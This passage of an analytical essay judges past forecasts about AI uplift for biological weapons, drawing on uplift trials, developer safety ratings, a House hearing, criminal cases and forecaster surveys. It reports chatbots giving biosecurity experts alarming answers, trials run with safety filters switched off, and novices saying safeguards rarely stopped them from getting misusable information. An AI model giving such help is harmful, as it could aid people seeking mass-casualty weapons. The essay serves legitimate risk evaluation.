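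Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to the GPT-5.5 versions. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version proposed experiments that largely matched a real, then-unpublished study. This is a single case, judged by the people who ran the test, but it counts against the view that an LLM can only repeat what is online. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern.

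Chat transcripts are more vivid evidence but harder to assess. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from April in which several biosecurity experts described alarming answers from chatbots. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If so, a model can partly compensate when users don't know what to ask, which Sandbrink had suggested might be an advantage of LLMs over search engines. But Relman is an expert, and he had no comparison group. He would not name the company or the pathogen, so others cannot check the answers' accuracy.

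The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford of Anthropic as saying that there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. That is a fair objection to treating a transcript as proof of uplift, but it is not evidence that the uplift is small, and Anthropic had by then run trials that found some uplift.

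### The House hearing of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biology. According to Mueller and Donoughe, the virology test came up throughout. One witness, Jassi Pannu, was a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Inglesby directs. In her written statement, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), she told members that some LLMs now outperformed expert virologists.

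Her statement gave lawmakers much more that they could look up than the 2023 statements had. She named the tests and included results that made AI look weaker. Models had not yet beaten experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 academic subjects. AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks on their own, still needed considerable development before they could work as independent computational biologists. She expected AI to play a growing part in serious biological risks "in the coming years" but gave no date.

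Her inference from test scores to attacks was less well supported. She wrote that uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". This would be true if those users lacked only knowledge, but none of the tests she cited measured whether people with an LLM could do the physical work. The first large laboratory trial on that question had finished in August, but its results would not be published for another two months.

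Pannu considered the risks of biological design tools neglected relative to those of LLMs. LLMs may increase the number of people who could attack, but design tools could raise "the ceiling of harm" by helping to create an agent worse than any existing one. Researchers had recently used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and had made working viruses from them. She added that current tools had significant limitations. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, also found limits on how accurately biological models could represent and predict how a pathogen causes disease.

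Pannu warned that AI agents were making design tools more accessible to people without training, because an LLM can operate them for the user. SecureBio has a test of this skill. Mueller and Donoughe reported that agents could use protein design tools effectively in 2025 but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design project.

Most of her five recommendations did not depend on how much chatbots help beginners. She wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to define which biological models are dangerous enough to need oversight and to track what LLMs can do. She also asked for mandatory gene synthesis screening, biosafety rules that cover designs made by AI, and limits on access to a narrow class of data about pathogens. The last proposal was not in the 2023 testimony. Her team had drafted five levels of control for biological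 data that would leave most data open. Because these controls would restrict what developers can train a model on, they would still matter if a user removed the model's safeguards.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* records Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, asking whether any early warning signs could identify the misuse of AI in biology. A witness, Mr McKnight, described sequencing samples from places such as airports and using software to judge whether they contained anything engineered. Such a system could save many lives, but it gives warning only once an agent exists. In her evidence to the Lords two years earlier, Dame Angela McLean had wanted an earlier warning, based on a description of the path to a weapon that would show when AI was making each stage easier.

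Democrats on the subcommittee objected to the hearing's priorities. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that the Trump administration had left the country less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether the virus was natural or made with AI. Pallone (2025), in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, accused the Republicans of living in an "alternate reality" while millions of people stood to lose health insurance. Neither argument was about whether AI provides uplift, but Clarke's is relevant to the consequences of an attack, because the harm depends on the state of public health as well as on the attacker.

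### Ratings that developers gave their own models

Pannu also told the subcommittee that no federal law required AI companies to report their safety tests to the government. Most of what the public knows about uplift from the newest models therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include tighter security for the model and filters aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models crossed the capability threshold for those protections. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Part of the reason it could not rule this out was a controlled trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times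 as high as those with only the internet.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, about a week before the prediction window opened. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Ten months earlier it had rated its o1 model "medium". OpenAI described the decision as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met its definition of "High", which was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

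A precautionary rating is a decision made under uncertainty, and a developer can make it while thinking the danger unlikely. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be *k* times as costly as protecting a harmless one. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, protection is worthwhile when *q* × *k* is greater than 1 − *q*, or

*q* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 20, the developer should add safeguards once it puts the probability above about 5 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, since neither company published a probability. But they show why anyone who cites the 2025 ratings as proof that AI had reached the threshold is claiming more than Anthropic or OpenAI did. The ratings do show that the companies' own tests no longer made them confident enough to go without the safeguards.

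Anthropic's later trials focused on experts. Biologists with doctorates scored nearly twice as high on a written task about reconstructing a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model scored an average of 64 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for those without it. That difference was statistically significant, unlike those in OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, but the graders did not consider the best plans fully viable.

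Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 assess known and novel weapons separately. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Witnesses in 2023 often did not distinguish between claims about known weapons and claims about novel ones. A model that helps someone reproduce an existing weapon supplies knowledge that some specialists already have, whereas help with a new weapon would enable something no one can do now.

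All of these are self-assessments. The developer, which has a commercial interest in the result, chooses the task, hires the graders, sets the threshold and decides what to publish. Outside testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SecureBio licenses its tests to several of the companies whose models it assesses, and it has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The UK AI Security Institute, the renamed successor to Hogarth's taskforce, is independent of the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments and could write workable protocols.

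### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices, the people Amodei had been most concerned about. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), gave them eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use LLMs, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and did all the work on a computer.

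Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three of those four. This is strong evidence that LLMs help novices solve written problems, a question that the RAND and OpenAI experiments had left open.

In many cases the LLMs alone scored higher than the novices who used them, apparently because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers. The training and safeguards meant to stop models from giving dangerous help did not hinder participants much, since 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty in obtaining information that could be misused.

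The study provides much less evidence about the rest of an attack. A novice who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets the mark without needing to understand it. In a laboratory, the novice would have to turn that answer into physical steps and work out what went wrong when one failed.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second trial was under way when Amodei's window opened. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants then worked separately in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

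Participants had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. They knew the goal of each task but received no protocol and no training except in safety. They had to work out what to do and choose the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

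The LLM group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under stronger safeguards. Critics could object that refusals held back the LLM teams in RAND's 2023 experiment, but that objection is much weaker here.

Before starting, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference between the groups means little, since two more in the LLM group would have put it ahead.

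Other measures favoured the LLM group. Keeping cells alive was the easiest of the central tasks, and 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant, at 79.7 per cent to 62.5 per cent. The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

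To make use of these partial results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under this model, there was a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that LLMs helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers devised it after they knew how few people had finished.

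| Trial | What participants did | Result with an LLM divided by result without |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Wrote plans | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts did a written virology task | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Experts wrote plans | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices solved problems on a computer | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | Novices completed three laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
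| Hong and colleagues, later estimate | Novices attempted a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because some compare average marks and others success rates, and the models and participants differed. But the contrast between the two novice trials is large, and the participants' experience helps explain it. LLMs gave good step-by-step instructions for looking after cells, but they often gave wrong answers on a harder task that required analysing genetic sequences, and users could not tell that the answers were wrong. The LLM group asked for supplies sooner than the internet group but chose the correct ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. As the weeks passed, the LLM group thought less of the help they were getting, while the internet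 group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

### What the trial leaves open

When Hong and colleagues decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group (about 31) would complete the central tasks. Only five people in the internet group and four in the LLM group did. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers calculated that if an LLM had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

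The result is more informative about absolute success. In a separate survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the LLM group would finish. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the LLM group's rate runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. The survey respondents clearly overestimated what beginners could do with the chatbots of mid-2025.

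The trial was in some respects easier than a real attack, so succeeding in it falls far short of making a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work. Nobody had to combine the stages, produce a large quantity of anything or avoid the police.

In other respects the trial was harder than a real attempt would be. An attacker could study between sessions, ask a friend or continue for a year. Participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the quickest way to find out what went wrong. More proficient users might have got much more from the same models, but the trial does not directly support that idea, because participants who used the LLMs more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at looking after cells.

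Two of the funders had a representative on the trial's advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that supplied the models. A result that reassures the public suits those companies, so readers have some reason for suspicion. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, kept the assessors unaware of who had used an LLM, and published the signs of uplift as well as the reassuring main result. They also warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

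The other published laboratory evidence is limited. In December 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had been preparing such work with OpenAI since 2024, reported a trial with ten novices. Those with an LLM seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial that small could have detected only a very large one. No comparable trial using models from 2026 appears to be public, and neither does any trial measuring how much an LLM helps trained biologists with laboratory work. However, experts did better with an LLM in Anthropic's written trials, and they would understand its answers better than beginners do.

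The lack of a trial with experts may be the most serious gap in the evidence. Novices have to overcome every barrier, so better help with one of them changes their results little. A trained biologist may be held up by a single unfamiliar technique and might succeed if an LLM explained it. A trial with experts would be expensive and would raise the same ethical problem that made OpenAI reluctant to enlarge its study in 2024.

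### Plots, blocked users and a lawsuit

Criminal cases and company reports are the closest evidence to a real attack, but they are few and seldom show what AI contributed. In the most relevant prosecution, India's National Investigation Agency charged a Hyderabad doctor and two other men in May 2026 with conspiring to poison people in public places with the toxin ricin, under the direction of Islamic State handlers abroad. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports the agency's allegation that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory. *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, adds that the men allegedly worked to recruit young people whom the handlers had radicalised.

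The claim that he used a chatbot has a weaker source. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) attributes it to an assessment by a private company, Indago Technologies, and not to the investigators. According to that assessment, he used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot for research. Investigators concluded that he had not produced usable ricin by the time the police intervened. If the company is right, a would-be attacker tried AI, but the case does not show uplift, since he was a doctor, also used search engines, and had not succeeded.

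An American case shows why such allegations need to be read cautiously. North Carolina prosecutors charged a woman in 2025 with attempting to murder her husband by poisoning him, then dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. In November her husband sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her plan to poison him with a toxic plant. The Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI in California alleges* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had banned the user and given information to the police. No court has established what happened, and a domestic poisoning would in any case be very different from an attack with a biological weapon.

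Anthropic made the most significant disclosure on 10 September 2026, when it said it had blocked scientists using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) reported that they were researchers outside the United States who had planned experiments on dangerous viruses and toxins. Some of the work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Some requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis.

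These users resemble the government scientists Matheny described in March 2023 more than the untrained individuals in Amodei's testimony. They evidently thought Claude was worth consulting, but it is unknown whether it told them anything they could not have found elsewhere. Their purpose is also unknown, because scientists also do gain-of-function research to prepare for natural outbreaks. The public has only Anthropic's judgement that the work looked suspicious. The disclosure is still better evidence than a red-team exercise in one respect, because these were real users pursuing their own aims.

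In the same Greek summary, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. He thought this could change as models built specifically for biology improve. In August 2026, scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature.

Most reports of terrorists using AI concern activities other than biological weapons. Alexe cites an analysis of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist spaces by Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online. Extremists there were using AI to produce propaganda faster and in more languages. But analysts who study what extremists post would see little of what someone privately asks a chatbot, so this is weak evidence about biological plots.

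The absence of an attributed attack is also weak evidence about what AI can do. An Indian defence institute cited by Alexe counted more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. That is slightly less than one a year. If AI had doubled the rate, a typical year would have about two cases, and one extra case in a year could easily be chance. The count would also miss attempts that failed at home without anyone noticing.

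## How the dated predictions held up

Biological attacks are too rare to show whether the witnesses were right, so a fairer test is what AI models and their users could do by the date of each prediction. Most of the witnesses worded their predictions loosely enough to fit many outcomes, so it also helps to state first what would have made each one right or wrong.

### Amodei's prediction, part by part

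Amodei expected models to improve greatly at biology. That prediction would be correct if successive models scored much higher on the same test, up to the level of specialists, and wrong if scores levelled off. By April 2025, three months before the predicted period began, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work, and newer models scored higher still in 2026. This part of his prediction was correct for both July 2025 and July 2026.

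Filling in "all the missing pieces" is a much harder standard. To meet it, a model would have to help with every specialised step reliably enough for experts to judge the whole plan workable. It would fail if its help was regularly wrong on even one step. The models of July 2025 probably failed, because in the laboratory trial then under way they often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, even though the task was harmless and simplified. In 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview wrote much better plans than biologists without it, but the graders did not consider the best plans fully viable. The fairest verdict for July 2026 is that models had come closer to the standard, but nobody had publicly shown that they met it.

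Amodei's own later statements are consistent with that. Halfway through the window, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that LLMs were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed for the whole process. He was a little more cautious about what people could do with that knowledge. He believed that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through every stage. In June 2026, a month before the window closed, he signed the open letter on DNA screening, which warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). A letter with dozens of signatories is a compromise, so its future tense is only a hint of his own view. But Amodei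 had access to tests that weren't public, and he did not claim that the barriers had gone.

He also said that all this would hold if appropriate safeguards were absent. The laboratory trial tested this by switching off the safeguards on the leading models of mid-2025, and beginners still gained no clear advantage in completing the work. Missing safeguards therefore do not appear to have been enough to produce the danger he described by July 2025, at least among novices. Developers may know whether the same was true by July 2026, but they have not published a comparable trial.

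The last part of the prediction was that many more people could then carry out a biological attack. A clear rise in the share of non-specialists who complete the practical work would support this, while nearly everyone failing with or without AI would count against it. The mid-2025 laboratory trial gave no sign of a large increase, although it could have missed a moderate one. Nobody has published a repeat with 2026 models or a laboratory trial with trained biologists, so this part of the prediction remains untested for July 2026.

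### Why the wording prevents a clean test

Amodei predicted "a substantial risk" that models would fill in every missing piece, but gave no number. One forecaster might use that phrase to mean 20 per cent and another to mean 60 per cent. If the models fall short, the first gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the second gave it 40 per cent, so the result favours the first forecaster by only two to one, and a reader cannot tell which probability Amodei meant.

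Arguably, the risk itself did arrive on time. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution in July. A danger that two leading developers cannot rule out, and spend money to prevent, is a substantial risk in the ordinary sense. But Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its decision, which is some of the best evidence for his forecast.

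The condition about safeguards causes a different problem, because it could mean at least three things:

- No developer has adequate protections. That world never existed, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 can test the prediction.
- At least one capable model lacks them. This was probably true, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that not every company had filters for biological weapons and that no rule obliged those who did to keep them. Whether any unprotected model was capable enough is unclear.
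- A particular model has its protections switched off. Researchers can test this, and it is the most useful reading.

Under the first reading, Amodei could claim to be right whatever happened. He could credit the safeguards if there was no attack, and blame their absence if there was one. That doesn't make the warning dishonest, since people give warnings in the hope that others will take precautions, but it does mean that a year without an attack should count neither for nor against him.

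Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, according to Amodei, who feared that competitors would drop theirs to save money. A forecast that depends on safeguards therefore depends on how companies respond to commercial pressure, which is at least as hard to predict as the technology.

### What a year without an attack can show

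Biological attacks were very rare long before chatbots. A medical journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites found that they made up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks.

The figures in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* show how little one can learn from a year without an epidemic. The paper models the annual probability that a lone terrorist causes one. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped significantly with the operational side, that probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. But the probability of a year with no such epidemic would still be 99.4 per cent with AI's help, compared with 99.9 per cent without it.

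Take someone who is undecided and gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance. After one quiet year, the probability that AI has had this effect falls to

0.994 ÷ (0.994 + 0.999) ≈ 49.9 per cent.

At that rate, it would take nearly 140 quiet years to make "no effect" twice as likely as the sixfold increase. The model is highly uncertain, as its author acknowledges, but the conclusion would hold even if its numbers were far off. A quiet year barely changes the odds, and it is not evidence that AI has made attacks easier.

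Amodei, too, wrote in the January essay that he "would bet against" attacks starting the moment they became widely possible. He reasoned that an attack might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular people, and that months of careful work may demand more patience than most disturbed people have. He called this gap between ability and willingness the best objection to his view, and thought sceptics rarely raised it.

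He replied that AI changes who has the ability. Today, someone able to cause an epidemic is probably a well-trained biologist with a career to lose, and so is unusually unlikely to want to cause one. If AI extended the skill to others, they would be closer to the general population in this respect. For example, suppose AI made the number of capable people ten times as large, and the newcomers were three times as likely as the specialists to want an attack. The number of people both able and willing would then be 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 times as large. This is a good argument for worrying about novices in particular, but it depends on AI giving them the ability, which is the least supported part of his prediction. It also depends on people who lacked the discipline to learn biology having enough to complete a long project with a chatbot.

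### Clifford, Alstott and the Lords committee

Clifford made his two-year forecast in June 2023, so it fell due in June 2025. He predicted that models would by then pose a threat that could kill many people, not that the deaths would have happened. The fair criterion is therefore whether careful tests showed that AI substantially helped people to make a biological weapon or carry out a lethal cyber attack. On biology, his result is much like Amodei's at the start of the window. The models contained a great deal of biological knowledge, and their developers could no longer rule out the danger, but novices gained no clear advantage in the laboratory.

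Clifford's forecast also covered cyber attacks, which makes it easier to satisfy. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyber attacks had already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage, while biological attacks had not. But he also thought cyber attacks were much less likely to kill people, and Clifford had forecast lethal threats. Clifford gave no probability for his forecast. When the interviewer asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero", according to The Irish Times.

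Clifford's other claim was that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons, so it has to be judged against the AI of 2023. Evidence that this AI had produced original, workable designs would confirm the claim, but there is none in the published experiments. OpenAI found that answers written with GPT-4 were no more original than those written without it. Clifford may have been thinking of biological design tools, which almost nobody had tested for misuse, so the claim is unsupported but not disproved.

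In September 2023, Alstott also made a claim about the present, saying that existing models could already assist with the "conception, design, and implementation" of attacks that would cause pandemics. If "assist" means giving more help than a library could, the claim can be tested by comparing people who used those models with people who had only the internet. The evidence on conception and design gives the claim weak support at most. RAND found no measurable advantage, while OpenAI found signs that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts write somewhat better answers. No study directly tested 2023 models on implementation, but two years later far stronger models gave novices little clear help with practical work. Alstott probably overstated how much the 2023 models could help with implementation, at least for people without training.

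Alstott based his forecast of a pandemic caused by one person partly on a second trend, the spread of cheaper and more reliable machines for making DNA. He gave no date for the forecast, so nobody can judge it wrong while AI is still improving.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the prediction with the clearest criterion. It judged a catastrophe in the UK not likely within three years of February 2024, so an AI-assisted biological attack there with more than 1,000 deaths would count against it. With a few months left, there is no public record of such an attack. But this was an easy forecast to get right. If the true risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of no attack in three years would still be 97 per cent, and if it was 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 99.7 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the outcome whether the committee estimated the danger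 well.

| Claim | Date due | Testable part | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models will improve greatly at biology | July 2025 to July 2026 | Scores of successive models on the same tests | July 2025: right. July 2026: right | High |
| Amodei: models may fill in "all the missing pieces" | Same | Whether experts judge complete plans workable | July 2025: probably not yet. July 2026: closer, but not shown | Moderate for 2025, low for 2026 |
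| Amodei: this holds if safeguards are absent | Same | What models do with safeguards off | July 2025: not for novices in a laboratory. July 2026: no public test | Moderate for 2025, low for 2026 |
| Amodei: many more people could then attack | Same | Novices' success at harmless laboratory work | July 2025: no sign of a large increase. July 2026: untested | Moderate for 2025, low for 2026 |
| Clifford: AI could pose threats that kill many people | June 2025 | Ability of models, not number of deaths | Right about knowledge; lethal threat unproven | Low |
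| Clifford: AI can already create new bioweapon recipes | June 2023 | Originality and quality of designs | Unsupported | Moderate |
| Alstott: existing models can assist with conception and design | September 2023 | Written work with and without a model | Weak support, mainly for experts | Moderate |
| Alstott: existing models can assist with implementation | September 2023 | Laboratory work with and without a model | Probably overstated for novices | Moderate |
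| Lords committee: no catastrophe likely in the UK | February 2027 | Whether a mass-casualty attack happens | Holding so far, but reveals little about the risk | High that it has held |

### How the claimants and their critics look back

In the biology section of his January essay, Amodei answered his critics but did not grade his own forecast. Sceptics had said in 2023 that Google already offered everything an attacker needed. Amodei replied that this was never true, because some key steps and much practical know-how were missing from Google. He added that by the end of 2023 LLMs were "clearly" supplying more than Google for some steps. Public experiments from that time give less clear evidence of this. Anthropic's unpublished tests may support his claim, but outsiders cannot check them.

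He then wrote that the sceptics "retreated" to a different objection, that LLMs provided theory but didn't help anyone through the whole process. This is unfair to at least some of them. In September 2023 Murdick had wanted the Senate to focus on physical materials, and a few months later OpenAI's researchers had stressed laboratory access and practical skill. Sceptics had often made both arguments from the beginning.

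Amodei answered the second objection by saying that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, LLMs might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. But the trial scored written plans, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high does not make success two and a half times as likely. A month after the essay appeared, the laboratory trial measured success more directly, with Claude Opus 4 among the models available. Its results were compatible with a doubling of novices' success, but a tripling was just outside the range for both the main outcome and the later estimate.

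The sceptics' claim that LLMs add nothing to the internet now looks wrong for written problems, which novices solved much better with LLMs. Their other claim, that practical work would remain a serious barrier, has held up far better, and in 2026 Drew Endy still doubted that chatbots had much overall effect.

Bengio told the Senate that misuse was already possible in 2023, and he later led the writing of the International AI Safety Report. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the report's second edition, describes the year between editions as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". This is one reader's interpretation, and it concerns changes after 2025, so it cannot show that Bengio was right about the models of 2023.

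In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay that cites work from June 2026, Amodei described the earlier period in milder terms than he had at the time. He wrote that it had been clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 that AI "might in the future" be able to produce biological weapons that threatened millions, but less clear how the risks would appear or how to test for them. He no longer gave a timeframe of two to three years, writing instead that biological risks "may soon follow" those that AI had already created in cybersecurity.

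Amodei's account of the policy also changed. In July 2023 he asked the Senate to make models pass safety tests before release. He later wrote that Anthropic had "ultimately" settled on transparency as the right approach for those years, because detailed laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. The word "ultimately" allows for a change of mind, but he did not mention his earlier request. By the time of the essay he was again calling for compulsory tests, with outside testers and a government power to block a model's release. The tests would cover four areas, including biological weapons.

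He has also made new forecasts of the same kind. *Axios' Behind the Curtain* (2026) traced the concerns in his January essay to a belief that AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners would arrive within a year or two. He also saw "a serious risk" of a major biological attack over a few years. In 2029, the word "serious" will make that forecast hard to judge, as "substantial" did with the earlier one.

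### What specialists expected

How good Amodei's forecast looks depends on what other informed people expected. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

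The institute also asked how that estimate would change if AI gained various abilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI could do that by early 2026, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times the original estimate. Most participants did not expect it until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

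On this measure, Amodei predicted the timing far better than the specialists did. The latest date in his forecast was July 2026, and the result came 15 months earlier. However, he had forecast something harder than a test score, so the comparison supports his view of how fast models would learn but is weaker evidence about weapons.

The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent comes from the experts' answer to a hypothetical question, which they gave before hearing about o3. Their answer might have been different afterwards, because someone who sees AI pass a test early may decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it seemed.

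A later survey suggests that this may have happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned 77 people about the laboratory trial after the trial's organisers contacted it in August 2025. By then o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the panel was different and the definition was slightly broader, including outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, but they show no sign of a fivefold increase.

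The experts in the first study agreed with Amodei that safeguards are important. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required DNA screening and developers kept their models closed and hard to trick. Those measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Amodei had asked the Senate for only some of them in 2023.

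By contrast, forecasters overestimated how well novices with LLMs would do at laboratory work. The virologists in the second survey expected 40 per cent of them to complete the central tasks, and even the generalists with the best records expected 16 per cent. Only 5.2 per cent did. Three months later, Parry and colleagues told 65 of the survey participants the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

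The forecasters would revise their median estimate again, raising it to 0.7 per cent, if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of participants succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without. They did not expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7 per cent with the models of 2026 and 11 per cent with those of 2030. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post on the same question, had given a much earlier date, late 2025, for when AI could help novices acquire and use biological weapons.
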